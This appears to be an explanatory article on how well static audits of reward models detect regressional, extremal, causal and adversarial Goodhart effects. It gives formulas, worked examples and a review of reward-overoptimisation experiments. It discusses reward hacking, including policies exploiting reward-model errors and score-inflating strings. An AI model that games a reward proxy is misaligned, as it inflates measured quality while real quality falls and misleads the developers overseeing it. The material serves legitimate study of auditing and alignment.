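# Which Goodhart effects a static audit of a reward model can detect

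## Reward models, static audits and the four Goodhart effects

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system. Developers train it on preference labels, which are judgements by people or another AI model about which of two outputs is better. Its scores then replace those judgements when developers train or run the system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it on language models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's LLaMA 2.

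Nobody can directly observe the true reward, which is what the developers actually want. Training instead raises a proxy reward, here the reward model's score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes together with real quality early in training, but reward hacking begins when further optimisation moves the system towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Researchers treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

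Before optimising anything against a reward model, developers usually run a static audit, in which they test the model on a fixed set of labelled examples and count its mistakes. Whether the audit can warn of problems depends on how the proxy (the reward model) diverges from the true reward. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that Garrabrant first proposed in 2017: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

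### Training a reward model and optimising against it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), includes an example from a public collection of human feedback. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the user to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label records only the preference, not the reason for it. The reason may have been the correct name, the greater length or the caveat, and a reward model that fits this label could end up rewarding any of them.

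To turn such labels into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the standard model gives each an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. A score has no meaning on its own, because only differences enter the formula and adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To train the reward model, developers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The standard model assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences,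 but Liu and colleagues point out that they often do not.

The policy is the model that produces the answers. The simplest way to use the reward model's scores is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Rejection sampling also trains the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert teaches it among the simpler methods in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course.

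Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. Developers start from a reference policy, typically one that has already learned to follow instructions, and search for a policy with a high average score. This search may drift far from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty: average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy). KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a policy that gives only the answers in the top 1 per cent of the reference policy's scores, in their old proportions, is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. Each nat lowers the objective by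 τ.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the typical curve of overoptimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while performance on the tasks that matter eventually falls.

### What a static audit measures

The most common form of the audit uses a held-out set, which consists of labelled comparisons of the same kind as the training data that the developers kept out of training. The usual result is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. This is a sensible measure, given that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines misspecification as a failure of the proxy to preserve the true ordering of outputs, but it is an average over one particular collection of pairs.

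Suppose the audit covers 2,000 answers from the reference policy, and the developers then use best-of-1,000. The winners come mostly from roughly the top thousandth of the score distribution, and the audit contains about two answers from that region. Ranking accuracy would hardly change if both scores were meaningless. Reinforcement learning may even produce answers that the reference policy would almost never have given. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the general point that a correlation between a surrogate and its target doesn't establish whether raising the surrogate will keep raising the target as optimisation pressure increases.

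To interpret an audit result, a reader therefore needs to know which distribution of answers the auditor used to estimate the error and which distribution the developers will use the score on. The four Goodhart effects vary in how these two distributions differ and in whether the difference matters.

### Regressional and extremal effects

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator, meaning whoever does the optimising, and a system with a set of possible states. A goal G gives each state its true value. The regulator can act only on a metric M, not on G, and admits each state s whose M(s) is at or above a threshold c. For a reward model, a state is a question and an answer, G is the true reward, and M is the model's score. A higher c means stronger optimisation, and best-of-n behaves much like a threshold that rises with n.

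The regressional model is M = G + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution. Random mistakes by annotators introduce roughly this kind of error into a reward model. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but its score probably also includes an error in its favor, so its true reward tends to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the simplest and most fundamental, since every inexact metric has it. It is also mild, because with this kind of noise the answer with the highest score still has the highest expected true reward, and developers only overestimate how good it is.

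Extremal effects occur when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. This can happen in two ways. In the first, model insufficiency, the metric is a simplification that works well enough in the observed range. Formally, M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′(s) is the error of the simplification. For example, a machine-learning system may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, but selection then moves towards states where those terms are large.

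Suppose, for example, that k caveats in an answer have a true value of k − 0.1k², and that annotators see only answers with zero, one or two caveats, whose true values are 0, 0.9 and 1.6. A reward model that adds one point per caveat ranks all three correctly, so its accuracy on noise-free comparisons among them is 100 per cent. But the true value peaks at 2.5 with five caveats and falls to zero at ten, where the reward model's score is ten.

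A finer audit of the same narrow range could have hinted at the error. Between one caveat and two, the reward model predicts a preference of 73 per cent, whereas annotators who follow the true values would show only 67 per cent. An audit with enough comparisons would detect that gap, but extrapolating from it to ten caveats would still be risky.

The second subtype, a change of regime, gives no such hint. In this subtype, G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. For a reward model, M might exceed a only on answers in a format that no annotator has judged. Labelled answers with M ≤ a then carry no information about y, however many there are.

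### Causal effects, and the line between selection and intervention

In the effects described so far, the regulator only sorts states. In a causal effect, the regulator acts on the system, and the action changes the relationship between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speed to choose sites for windmills. The model may have been correct before the windmills were built, but enough of them in one place change the wind.

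They describe three interventions, each on a different part of the causal structure. In the first, the regulator acts on a cause that the goal and the metric share. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises the scores on two tests at once, and afterwards the two scores probably correlate less, because the remaining differences between pupils have other sources. The pupils may well be better off, but there is no longer any point in optimising the score further. In an intermediary intervention, the regulator fixes a variable on the path from goal to metric, so that the metric can rise while the goal stays the same and the two become independent. Metric manipulation sets the metric directly, as when the teacher changes the grades. For a reward model, this would be a program that overwrites the stored scores.

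A question-answering example illustrates the intermediary case. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are right, and it names a source in half of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones. The reward model gives a point for naming a source. It looks good on a held-out set, because when a right answer is compared with a wrong one and exactly one of them names a source, the right one wins 90 per cent of the time. The developers can exploit the score in two ways. If they keep only the answers that name a source, 83 per cent of those are right. If they train the policy to attach a source to every answer, every answer gets the full score but still only 50 per cent are right. Counting only correctness and whether a source is named, the first distribution is 1.2 nats from the reference policy and the second is 1.5, so KL divergence hardly distinguishes them.

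The first procedure is selection, which discards low-scoring answers but doesn't change the process that produces answers. For any question and any score m, the surviving answers with that score are a fair sample of all the answers that had it before, so the distribution of true reward given the score, P(G | M = m), stays the same. The second is intervention, which changes the process, so the feature appears for a new reason. The relevant distribution is then P(G | do(M = m)), in the notation of causal inference. This is the distribution of true reward once someone has brought the score to m by acting on the system, and it can differ from P(G | M = m).

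It follows, on Manheim and Garrabrant's account, that a regulator who only selects outcomes with a high proxy value cannot suffer a causal effect, though misunderstanding the causal structure can worsen a regressional or extremal one. One of their examples bears directly on audits. Suppose a shared cause, say the easiness of the question, raises both the score and the quality of answers, which are otherwise unrelated. Score and quality then correlate across many questions. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same question, where the shared cause is constant and the correlation is zero. A correlation pooled across questions would therefore wrongly suggest that the score can pick out better answers, an error that ranking accuracy on pairs from the same question avoids.

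Best-of-n is pure selection, but reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The exact solution of the objective with the KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues set out, multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales. Two answers to the same question with equal scores therefore keep their relative probabilities, so P(G | M = m) for that question does not change. In the example with sources, the exact solution would approach 83 per cent right answers as τ shrinks. Actual training only approximates this solution, by small changes to parameters that all answers share, and attaching a source to everything may be easier to learn. The extent to which a given training run is selection or intervention is an empirical question.

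The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction between two kinds of optimiser. A selection process can try any option, and trying one does not change the quality of the others. A controller, such as a missile's guidance system, follows a single path, and each step changes which options remain. The second part of *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, a series of posts by Manheim, adds that a causal effect needs little optimisation pressure, because it comes from breaking something in the causal structure and can happen close to the points that people have explored. Capping optimisation is a sensible defence against extremal effects but gives less protection against causal ones.

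### Adversarial effects

The fourth category adds an agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by how the agent comes to influence the metric M. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal, knows that the regulator will select on M, and applies its own selection first. For example, an advertiser who learns which reward model will filter a pool of answers can submit high-scoring answers that mention its product. Manheim and Garrabrant formalize this as a model of Campbell's law, in which the agent's goal correlates with the agent's own metric only among the states that the regulator selects.

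In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the pressure by offering the agent an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Formally, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the system. For example, if a company pays outside contractors for answers based on the reward model's scores, and no answer in the audit contained a fabricated quotation, the contractors may be the first to discover how the reward model scores one. In the non-causal variant, the agent applies only selection pressure, which worsens a regressional effect or causes an extremal one.

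For an audit, these cases differ from the others because the distribution of answers depends on the reward model. Someone who knows or can find out how the model scores answers will choose answers accordingly, and there is no reason to expect examples collected before that discovery to include them.

### Disputes about the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the regressional effect is not Goodhart's law. If a score tracks quality imperfectly but steadily, a higher score still means better quality on average, and the score is no worse a measure at the top than in the middle. On this view, the effect is just the obvious fact that someone who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimise it perfectly. The post acknowledges that the correlation usually drops within a narrow range of scores, but treats this as irrelevant.

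Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse that drop formally in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, for a goal and an error that are both normally distributed. If the goal has the larger variance, then among states whose metric exceeds a rising threshold, the average goal grows without limit, in proportion to the threshold, while the correlation between goal and metric falls to zero. They call this outcome "benign". The effect is "weak" if the goal levels off below its maximum and "strong" if it falls to its minimum. For example, with a goal variance of four and an independent error variance of one, the correlation is 0.89 over all answers and about 0.46 among the top thousandth by score, but the average true reward of that top thousandth is still three standard deviations above the mean.

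So the relationship does collapse in the sense that Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires, but the collapse does no harm. The lack of harm matters more to someone auditing a reward model. Noise alone would produce a low correlation among the highest-scoring answers, so a low correlation does not by itself show that optimisation has begun to do damage.

Another complaint in the post is that the "adversarial" category is very broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the other categories are defined statistically. By the time of writing, the author had more or less accepted the mixed definitions, because no single formalism seems to cover everything, and suggested subdividing the category instead, for example into incentives whose optimum is in the wrong place and cases where the agent corrupts the information it reports. In a comment on the post, a co-author of the taxonomy paper,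 evidently Manheim, concedes that the adversarial part needed more work. He also says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

If that is right, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure and the other three labels describe how it came about, so one failure can have two or more labels. For example, an answer with fifteen caveats is extremal because it lies outside the range that annotators saw. If training put the caveats there regardless of content, the failure is also causal, and if a contractor wrote them to collect a higher fee, it is also a cobra effect. When the policy itself produces such answers under training, whether the failure is adversarial depends on whether one regards the policy as an agent with a goal, and the taxonomy is of little help in deciding that. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that the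 forms often occur together.

Other writers classify Goodhart effects differently. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* collects examples from government, evolution and artificial intelligence and finds the same core phenomenon in all of them, a pressure that pushes an imperfect proxy away from the goal. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz traces every such failure to a mistaken belief about causes. The belief may be wrong about which variables influence which, the form of that influence, or the distribution of chance factors. Mateusz credits these ideas to Justin, a colleague at the research group Convergence Analysis.

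His second axis, which he treats as secondary, classifies errors by why the belief was mistaken, and it may be the more useful one for audits. The belief may have been wrong from the start, gone out of date, or been right until the intervention made it false. Only the first kind of error already exists on the day of a static audit.

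## A reward model with independent noise

Random noise is already present in a reward model when it is audited. If the noise has the same distribution for every answer, the error distribution measured on a held-out set also applies to the answers that optimisation later searches over. This makes it the easiest Goodhart effect to audit. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the auditor can calculate in advance how far the true reward will fall short of the proxy.

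### The expected true reward at a given score

In the regressional model, the proxy reward is M = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise. Both are normally distributed, with mean zero for now. The developers see M and want to know the average X among answers with that score.

Take the quantity X − kM for some constant k. Its covariance with M is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero when k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so with this k the average of X − kM is zero at every score, and the average of X at score m is km. If the means are not zero, the same factor applies to the excess over the mean:

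E[X | M = m] = E[X] + (m − E[M]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for noise with a distribution of any shape, as long as the noise stays within a narrow enough range.

Suppose Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.5. The factor is then 1/1.5, or 2/3, so an answer that scores three points above average has an expected true reward two points above average. The standard deviation of M is 1.22. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-1000 has an average score of about 3.97 and an average true reward of about 2.65, a gap of 1.32. Without noise, the winner's true reward would average 3.24, so the noise lowers it by 0.59.

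*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this effect to Harrison and March, who wrote about "post-decision surprise" in 1984, and to Smith and Winkler, who called it the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same shrinkage for a system that proposes several changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured effect. The result has the form of the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection equals heritability times the advantage of the selected parents.

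An acceptance rule can make the overstatement worse. In one of that paper's examples, a single proposed change has a true effect of −e, and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. The average error over all measurements is zero, but if the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the average error among accepted changes is 1.53e.

The correction can be large. *SAGE* (2026), which applies it to experiments with prompts, estimates a standard deviation of 1.88 per cent for the variants' true effects, against an average standard error of 3.05 per cent. With that average error, the factor is 0.28, so nearly three quarters of a winning variant's apparent lead over the mean is noise.

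### From ranking accuracy to a predicted shortfall

An auditor does not know the two variances but can measure ranking accuracy on a held-out set, which in this setup is enough to find the shrinkage factor. For two random answers to the same question, the difference in true reward and the difference in score are jointly normal. Their correlation ρ equals the correlation between X and M, and ρ² is the shrinkage factor. In the example, ρ is 0.816.

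The link between ρ and accuracy is geometric. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two lines that meet at an angle of arccos ρ, where the point is equally likely to lie in any direction. The projections have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The share of misranked pairs is therefore arccos(ρ)/π, and

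ranking accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For ρ = 0.816 this gives 80.4 per cent. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the same relationship as an integral, call it too complex to solve analytically, and plot it numerically. The closed form is easier for an auditor to use because it inverts directly to ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

| Ranking accuracy | Correlation ρ | Shrinkage factor ρ² | True reward of the best of 1,000, in standard deviations |
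|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.24 |

Suppose the reward model ranks 1,608 of 2,000 held-out comparisons correctly, which is 80.4 per cent. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 78.7 to 82.1 per cent. Applying the formula to both ends gives a shrinkage factor between 0.61 and 0.72. For a winner with a score of 3.97, the auditor would predict a true reward between 2.4 and 2.8, and a shortfall between 1.1 and 1.5. With only 200 comparisons, the interval for the factor would run from 0.50 to 0.82. Both intervals should be wider if many comparisons share a question, because the calculation treats the comparisons as independent.

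The predicted overstatement depends on the units of the score. If the developers multiply every score by 2/3, the ranking accuracy and the winner stay the same, but the score now equals the expected true reward, so the overstatement disappears. A well-calibrated reward model may already include this correction. Rescaling does not change the loss of 0.59 relative to a perfect scorer. Because the overstatement depends on units, the last column of the table uses standard deviations. The winner's true reward, in standard deviations of true reward, is ρ times its score in standard deviations of the score.

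A held-out set that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones will produce high accuracy and an overly optimistic prediction. Outside the normal model, accuracy also no longer determines the other quantities, partly because it treats all misranked pairs as equally harmful, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out.

### What a fall in the true reward implies

The shrinkage factor is always positive, so in this model more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. Going from best-of-1000 to best-of-10,000 raises the average winning score from 3.97 to 4.72 and the average true reward from 2.65 to 3.14, though the gain per extra sample becomes small.

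Gao and colleagues use this as a test. In their experiments, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward, which rose with the proxy at first and later fell. They conclude that either the noise violates the assumptions or another Goodhart effect is present, and they expect extremal effects to be mainly responsible. Wen and colleagues likewise find pairs of proxy and gold models that lie off the curve the normal model predicts.

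The audit gives a prediction that later measurements can refute. The assumed noise is enough to explain a shortfall inside the predicted interval, but not a larger shortfall or a fall in the true reward. A fall does not show which assumption failed. It could be the assumption about the shape of the noise, its independence from the true reward, or the accuracy of the labels.

### Heavy-tailed errors

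A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are the standard example. When the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large, not because both are fairly large. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a very high score is mostly error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting answers that score above a threshold, when the reward model's error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, this average grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper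 bound.

The true reward can also decline as selection gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a measure of it with power-law error. In one of its cases, the overall correlation between goal and measure is above 0.9999, yet the average goal first rises with selection, then drops sharply, and ends where it began. This happens because, under a power law, answers that need a larger error to pass the threshold overshoot it by more on average. Suppose the density of the error falls as the fourth power of its size and the threshold is 11. An answer worth 1 needs an error of at least 10 and, if it passes, scores 16 on average. An answer worth 0 needs an error of at least 11 and, if it passes, scores 16.5 on average. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore score higher on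 average.

The outcome depends on how thick the goal's tail is relative to the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both follow power laws and the goal's tail is thicker, the correlation at the top approaches one. For the unfavourable cases, they suggest as a rough guide that safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires an overall correlation of 0.99995. The reward model in the example has a correlation of only 0.816.

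A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy gives answers with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand. Those answers add at least ten points to the average score. The reference policy gives them only one time in a trillion, but they are still so rare under the new policy that the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats. With standard normal noise, raising the average error by ten points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, an arbitrarily small KL divergence and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. They add that other policies can also score highly, and that the dynamics of training determine whether a system ends up with one of these.

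### Why a finite sample measures the variance better than the tail

Every observation helps to estimate the variance. If an auditor could see the errors of 2,000 answers directly, and those errors were normally distributed, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 3 per cent. But only extreme observations carry information about the tail, and a sample of that size contains very few. To say anything about errors rarer than those in the sample, the auditor has to assume that the tail continues in the same shape. A heavy enough tail also makes the variance estimate unreliable, because the estimate then depends on whether the sample happens to include one of the rare values.

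In a variant of the worked example, one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality, contains a string of characters that raises its score by 20 points. An audit of 2,000 comparisons covers 4,000 answers and has a 67 per cent chance of including no such answer. If it includes one, the ranking accuracy changes by at most 0.05 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. Either way, the audit result looks the same as it would with harmless noise. Yet the average true reward now falls under stronger optimisation, from about 2.4 for best-of-1000 to about 1.3 for best-of-10,000. Without the defect, it rises from 2.65 to 3.14.

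Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of real reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat generated. The scores of one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normal on the generated text. The evidence on random tokens was ambiguous, because an outlier could indicate a heavy tail but one statistic was consistent with a light tail.

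The experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly, because sampling is an inefficient way to explore the extreme tail. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output, but it was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is decent evidence that these models do not have the catastrophic kind of tail, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores plausibly imply light-tailed errors, but the experiment did not measure the errors.

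### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, since a reward model may well make larger mistakes on bad answers than on good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and allow a covariance c between a normal goal with variance a and a normal error with variance b. The shrinkage factor then becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). In the example, a covariance of 0.2 lowers the factor from 0.67 to 0.63, and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.73. They require the goal to have the larger variance, which keeps the factor positive because the covariance then always exceeds −a.

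This kind of dependence is fairly harmless for the auditor. As long as true reward and score are jointly normal, the auditor can still convert accuracy to ρ, and the winner's true reward is still ρ times its score, with both measured in standard deviations. Only the equality between ρ² and the shrinkage factor fails. If the dependence were so strong that higher scores meant worse answers, ranking accuracy would be below 50 per cent, and any reasonable audit would detect this.

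Other forms of dependence are much harder to detect. Kwa and colleagues give an example with no heavy tails. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every value of the true reward. An answer with a high score is then far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than an excellent one. The average true reward is 0.70 just above a score of 1 and 0.29 at a score of 4. As the score grows further, the average tends to one, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest error to reach a given score. This doesn't affect their conclusion that the proxy can rise without limit while the true reward stays bounded.

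Measuring the size of the error at each value of the goal would reveal the problem in that example, but not in one that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, and only its tail is thicker where the goal's value is lower. Stronger selection for high reward then drives the average value of the goal towards minus infinity.

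A lighter tail is not always safer. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are likely only when the goal is small. Among cases whose error exceeds ten times its minimum, the average goal is 1/100 for one power-law tail and 1/1000 for the next lighter one. This is because, with a lighter tail, the goal must be smaller to produce the same error.

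El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system in which goal and measure have a correlation of 0.8, close to the 0.816 of the worked example. The candidate algorithms differ in how large a step they take when adjusting their recommendations, and the measure underestimates how much past recommendations shape what the user says they want. If goal and measure were jointly normal, choosing the candidate with the highest measure would secure 80 per cent of the attainable gain over the average. In the simulation, the candidate with the highest measure out of 100,000 had a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive, not compelling, which seems right for a toy model with hand-picked parameters, but it does show that a correlation guarantees little without the assumption of normality.

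*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar result for models used to choose treatments. In its stylised example, the model is accurate and calibrated on average, and the evaluators use separate data. But the model's errors occur where data are sparse, and the optimiser's choices fall in the same region, so none of the predicted benefit is real.

Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains why the gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, because the open reward models that Kwa's group tested seemed light-tailed. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's models had heavier tails than the open ones.

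### Noisy labels and shared biases

So far the held-out labels have been correct. Suppose instead that an annotator judges each answer by X + A, where A is the annotator's independent error with variance 0.25. Most of the annotator's mistakes are on pairs of answers with similar true rewards. The reward model from the example now agrees with the labels on 76 per cent of comparisons instead of 80. An auditor who takes the labels as correct calculates a shrinkage factor of 0.53 and predicts a true reward of 2.1 for best-of-1000, when it is still 2.65.

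Independent label noise therefore makes the audit too pessimistic, and the auditor can correct for it by having two annotators label the same comparisons. Here they agree 79.5 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of 0.8 between their judgements. Dividing 0.53 by 0.8 recovers the factor of 2/3. Noise in the training labels needs no correction, because any effect it has on the scores is part of Z and lowers held-out accuracy.

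A bias that the annotators share has the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues mention annotators who choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They note that their experiments exclude this source of overoptimisation because the gold reward is correct by definition.

Suppose annotators reward X + B, where X is the true reward and B is the appeal of a confident tone, which is independent of X. Let X have a variance of 0.7 and B a variance of 0.3, so that X + B has a variance of 1, as the true reward had before. The reward model learns X + B + Z, where the noise Z again has a variance of 0.5. If the same kind of annotators label the held-out set, the ranking accuracy is again 80.4 per cent, and the auditor again predicts 2.65 for best-of-1000. That prediction is correct for X + B, but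 only 1.85 of it is true reward, and the other 0.79 is the appeal of a confident tone.

More labels from the same source would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Adding a second annotator with the same bias would not help, because the shared bias would make the two agree, and an auditor correcting for noise would count that agreement as reliability. The auditor needs labels from people without the bias, such as experts who check every claim and ignore the tone. On their labels, the same reward model would have a ranking accuracy of 74 per cent.

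## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a known true reward

Plotting true reward against optimisation takes many labels, because the effects are small and each point on the curve needs its own sample. Human labels on that scale are expensive, so in their 2022 experiment Gao and colleagues treated one large reward model as the truth. Its score, the gold reward, is available for any answer, so they could optimise a policy against a smaller proxy and track the gold reward throughout.

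### The 2022 experiment

The set-up followed InstructGPT's. The policies were GPT-3-series models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of policy answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random mistakes. Gao and colleagues held out 10 per cent of the pairs and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They excluded two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

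They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

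The average gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, but the gold rewards for individual questions were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

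### The two curves

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The following curves fitted the average gold reward R best:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α and β were fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the peak score.) The gold reward returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β ln d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

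With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which is 4 nats, or roughly best-of-147. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which requires about 24 million samples per question. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 0.90 at 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

In the actual experiment, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in raising the gold reward and in lowering it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing amounts of optimisation across methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The two methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward.

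For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all proxy sizes and only β changed. Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold reward. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

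### How the coefficients map onto the four effects

Under the shrinkage formula, if the only error were normal noise, the gold reward would be a constant fraction of the proxy reward. Since the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, the gold reward would then do so too, with a smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as a measure of regressional error. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal error, as optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

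The table applies this reading to the illustrative best-of-n curve, with an assumed proxy slope of 1.5.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap attributed to regressional error | Gap attributed to extremal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.65 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.74 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 2.50 |

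"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal error will look like regressional error in its experiments. For example, if a proxy rewards length because informative answers tend to be long, optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts no adversarial error, because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautions that the curves may break down for models that can.

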